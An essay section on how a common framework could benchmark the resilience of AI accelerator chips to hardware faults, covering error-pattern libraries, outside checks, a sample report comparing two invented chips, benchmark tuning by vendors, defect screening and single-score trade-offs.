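The margin of error on a measured failure rate is about 20 percent with 100 failures and about 10 percent with 400. A framework could require at least 400 failures of each kind reported, however many injections that takes. The laboratory should publish the list of injected faults along with the outcomes. It should also restore the system before each injection, as Vieira and Madeira did, so that one fault's effects don't carry over to the next.

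The vendor also has to disclose which protections were on during testing. At a minimum, it should test the chip with the protection settings it is sold with. A second test without protection would be useful but isn't always possible. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the V100 only with error-correcting code (ECC) on, because its main memory is so close to the processor that the beam can't avoid hitting it. Protection can also increase detected errors, which a count of silent errors would miss. On the K40, ECC raised the rate of detected errors by up to 30 percent.

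Finally, the report needs to give absolute failure rates, both per hour and per unit of work. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative rates, with a separate reference value for each GPU, to protect business-sensitive information. Readers can compare networks on the same GPU but can't tell which GPU failed more often. A vendor that wants to be in a public comparison would have to disclose its absolute rates.

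### Sharing error patterns instead of chip designs

The hardest of these requirements is a common set of faults for chips with different circuits. Vendors could avoid the need for one by simulating faults in their own confidential designs and publishing only the resulting errors. A common software tool would then inject those errors into the reference networks, perhaps using the template that Tung and colleagues propose for drawing errors from simulation results. With this template, the tool writes an operation's output as one long list and cuts it into chunks that match the regular spacing of the errors. For each chunk, it uses the statistics for the chosen hardware unit to draw the positions of the errors, and then the kind of wrong value at each position.

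Suppose the output is a matrix of 4 rows and 16 columns, whose 64 numbers, listed row by row, form two chunks of 32. In the NVIDIA simulation, errors from faulty tensor cores tended to recur every 16 addresses. If the pattern starts at the fourth position, the tool corrupts positions 4, 20, 36 and 52, which are the fourth number in each row. It might set one of them to zero and flip two bits in each of the others, which could turn 1.5 into 1.875.

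Other designs can use the same template with different numbers. On a weight-stationary array with 128 columns, a defective multiplier can corrupt every 128th number in the list if the matrix width is a multiple of 128. The vendor would then publish a chunk size of 128 instead of 32. The tool wouldn't need any information about what causes this spacing.

The template covers only silent errors. Comparing chips would also require vendors to publish how often each unit develops a fault, what share of those faults have no effect, and what share cause a detected error, crash or hang. Without these figures, the tool would not capture one of the main differences between a chip that stops after a fault and one that keeps running.

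For training, the framework would also have to specify when errors happen. Tyagi and colleagues use seven settings: the faulty GPU, the layer, the phase of the training step, the step at which errors begin, their rate, the share of values they corrupt and the bits they flip. The GPU, starting step and rate stay fixed throughout a run because they are properties of the defect. The tool draws a new layer, phase and pattern each time because different parts of the calculation pass through the defective circuit.

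An average over many faults may not describe any real defect. A vendor should therefore publish a library of patterns from individual faults, and the tool should pick one fault for each experiment.

Standards for exchanging such data are beginning to appear. IEEE's *Approved Draft Standard for the Enablement of Functional Safety Interoperability with Reliability* (2026), approved on 4 November, covers the exchange of failure rates, vulnerability factors and radiation-test data. Accellera's *Functional Safety Language Standard* (2026), a draft from an industry group, lets a supplier list the ways a part can fail and give the percentage of permanent and transient faults that are safe for each one, with separate fields for estimates and measurements. The command has no field for the pattern of wrong bits, but suppliers can add one. NVIDIA, Intel and Arm were on the committee that voted on the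 draft.

### How outsiders could check the patterns

A vendor could leave the worst error patterns out of its library, or its simulation could be wrong. For radiation, an outside laboratory could test the library by running matrix multiplications in a neutron beam and sorting the wrong outputs into single values, lines and blocks. If the library predicts that 30 percent of errors are single wrong values, a laboratory that records 100 errors should find between 21 and 39 of that kind. A count of 55 would mean the library is wrong or the simulation left out an important part of the chip.

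Researchers can't use a beam to check the patterns for manufacturing defects, such as the stuck-at patterns from the NVIDIA simulation. They need chips already known to be defective, like the machines that Pei and colleagues used. They could run the vendor's own test programs on each chip and check whether the library contains the errors they observe. If 3 of 12 chips produced errors missing from the library, the best estimate would be that it misses a quarter of defects, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 57 percent. Operators would have to lend more chips to narrow that range. The sample would also leave out defects that nobody has detected yet.

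Universities could test the method itself without a vendor's help by using an open design such as NVDLA or Gemmini. They could extract the patterns, inject them in software and compare the results with a full RTL simulation.

### A sample report for two invented chips

A one-page report might look like this, where "stoppages" are detected errors, crashes and hangs.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
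| Faults | radiation, whole chip | radiation, whole chip |
| Raw fault rate at sea level | 2,000 FIT | 6,000 FIT |
| Injection | vendor's patterns, common tool | vendor's patterns, common tool |
| Network and inputs | reference image classifier in BF16, fixed images | the same |
| Software | compiler 4.2, full record attached | compiler 11.0, full record attached |
| Protection, as sold | ECC on registers and caches, duplicate scheduler | ECC on caches |
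| Faults injected | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Silent changes of the top answer | 400 | 360 |
| Stoppages | 3,000 | 500 |
| Silent failures per billion hours | 8.0 (6.2–9.8) | 21.6 (16.7–26.5) |
| Stoppages per billion hours | 60 (48–72) | 30 (23–37) |
| Images per hour | 10 million | 30 million |
| Silent failures per quadrillion images | 0.80 (0.62–0.98) | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) |
| Defect patterns that change an answer | 12%, sampled by area | 9%, sampled by location |

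Chip A's silent failure rate is 2,000 × 400 ÷ 100,000, or 8 FIT. The ranges in brackets combine the sampling margin with an assumed uncertainty of 20 percent in the raw fault rate and the tool's calibration. For chip A's silent failures, the sampling margin is 9.8 percent, so the total is √(20² + 9.8²), or about 22 percent.

A buyer can conclude that chip B gives silent wrong answers about 2.7 times as often per hour as chip A, and that chip A stops about twice as often. Both differences are much larger than the uncertainty.

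The buyer can't tell which chip has fewer silent failures per image, because the ranges overlap almost completely. More injections wouldn't help, because even with a perfect sample, the 20 percent uncertainty for each chip would leave their ratio uncertain by about 28 percent, and the measured gap is only 10 percent. The laboratories would need better beam data and calibration.

The counts of 400 and 360 don't show that chip B is better either, since radiation causes three times as many faults in it. The laboratories sampled the faults by different rules, so the two percentages for defects can't be compared unless one laboratory repeats its test using the other's rules.

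The report also does not cover language models, training, or how many defective units a buyer would find in a delivery. Even the 8 FIT figure does not predict how chip A will perform in service. Similarly, Vieira and Madeira say their benchmark's results are useful for comparing systems but not for predicting how a system will perform in the field.

### Tuning a chip for the benchmark

Vendors may improve their results on a fixed benchmark without improving their products much. Vieira and Madeira observed that the database systems with the best speed results were often very different from the ones customers used. A chip vendor could protect only the circuits that the reference network uses, or write special software that repeats the network's most sensitive calculations.

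Hidden tests would make it harder for vendors to tune a chip to the benchmark. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design accelerators, pairs each public test with an unpublished variation that follows the same rules. For example, a public test checks the rounding of positive numbers, and its hidden counterpart checks negative ones. Other hidden tests use different input sequences or load a second set of weights. A resilience benchmark could publish its rules and practice models, then use new faults, new images and newly trained weights for the official run. A vendor could still tune the chip for image classifiers in general, but that would also help its customers.

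Even if the tests are hidden, a vendor could publish error patterns that make its hardware look good. Preventing this requires checking the patterns against beam tests and defective chips. An independent laboratory would have to choose the samples and keep the hidden tests secret.

### Defects that appear only in real workloads

Some defective chips pass every synthetic test and then fail on a real job, as ByteDance found with many of its GPUs. Whether a fault appears can depend on the size of the job. One of the machines that Pei and colleagues tested made no errors when it trained a language model with a hidden size of 1,024 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), but made errors at 2,048. Another worked correctly at 2,304 and produced NaNs at 6,144. Both machines would have passed a benchmark that ran only small models. Pei and colleagues suggest that such models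 may not reach the faulty circuits or may not keep the hardware busy enough.

This is a good argument against using a design benchmark to screen individual chips, but a weaker one against the benchmark itself, because in a design evaluation the experimenter injects the fault and doesn't have to find it. The workload still affects how often a fault does harm, so the reference collection needs models large enough to fill the chip. But design evaluation and device screening should have separate frameworks.

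A framework for screening would have to specify the test's length, voltage, clock speed and temperature. It would also have to specify how often to repeat the test, because a device may start to fail only after months of use (Meta, 2025). Experimenters would report the share of defective chips that the test catches and the share of healthy chips that it rejects. They would measure both on chips whose condition they already know, and list the earlier tests those chips went through.

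A common framework should specify a shared set of chips with known defects rather than a single screening test. Companies could then compare their different tests by running them on the same chips. If every company used the same test, they would all miss the same defects. Mitra and colleagues report that the tests of vendors and data-centre operators are sometimes too similar, which makes it harder to estimate how many defective chips both have missed.

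Companies can still share tests as a starting point. Intel has published OpenDCDiag, a framework with sample tests for CPUs. However, Computer Architecture Today, a blog on processor design, cautions that it is unclear how well vendors' tests represent typical data-centre work. Another option is to build tests into the chip. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that stores test patterns in a separate memory and runs them while the chip is in service. In one study, this took up 1 percent of the chip's area, 1 percent of its power and 3 percent of its speed during testing. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have introduced versions of this method. Such tests are independent of the customer's workload but rely on fault models that match real defects poorly.

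### One score for cars and training clusters

A single score would make the results easier to use, but it would require weighting different kinds of failure, and users don't agree on the weights. In the sample report, chip A has 68 failures of all kinds per billion hours and chip B has about 52, so a score based on the total would rank B higher.

A car maker might reasonably choose A if the car has a backup computer that takes over when the main chip stops, because a stoppage is then much less dangerous than a wrong answer that nobody notices. Chip A has 30 more stoppages per billion hours than B but 13.6 fewer silent failures, so it is the better choice whenever a silent failure is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a stoppage.

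A data centre that classifies images would need three of chip A to do the work of one chip B. Per billion hours, the three would have 24 silent failures and 180 stoppages, compared with 21.6 and 30 for the single chip B. The data centre should choose B almost regardless of how it weighs the two kinds of failure.

The best answer is to publish all the counts and let buyers apply their own weights. Each main use could also have its own standard set of tests. A test for cars would run road scenes on one chip and report failures per hour. A test for training clusters would use complete training runs with lasting defects. The runs in *LLM-PRISM* took about 11,500 hours of computing, even though the models were very small by current standards. Both tests could use the same library of error patterns, so the vendor would have to run the slow circuit simulations only once for each chip design.
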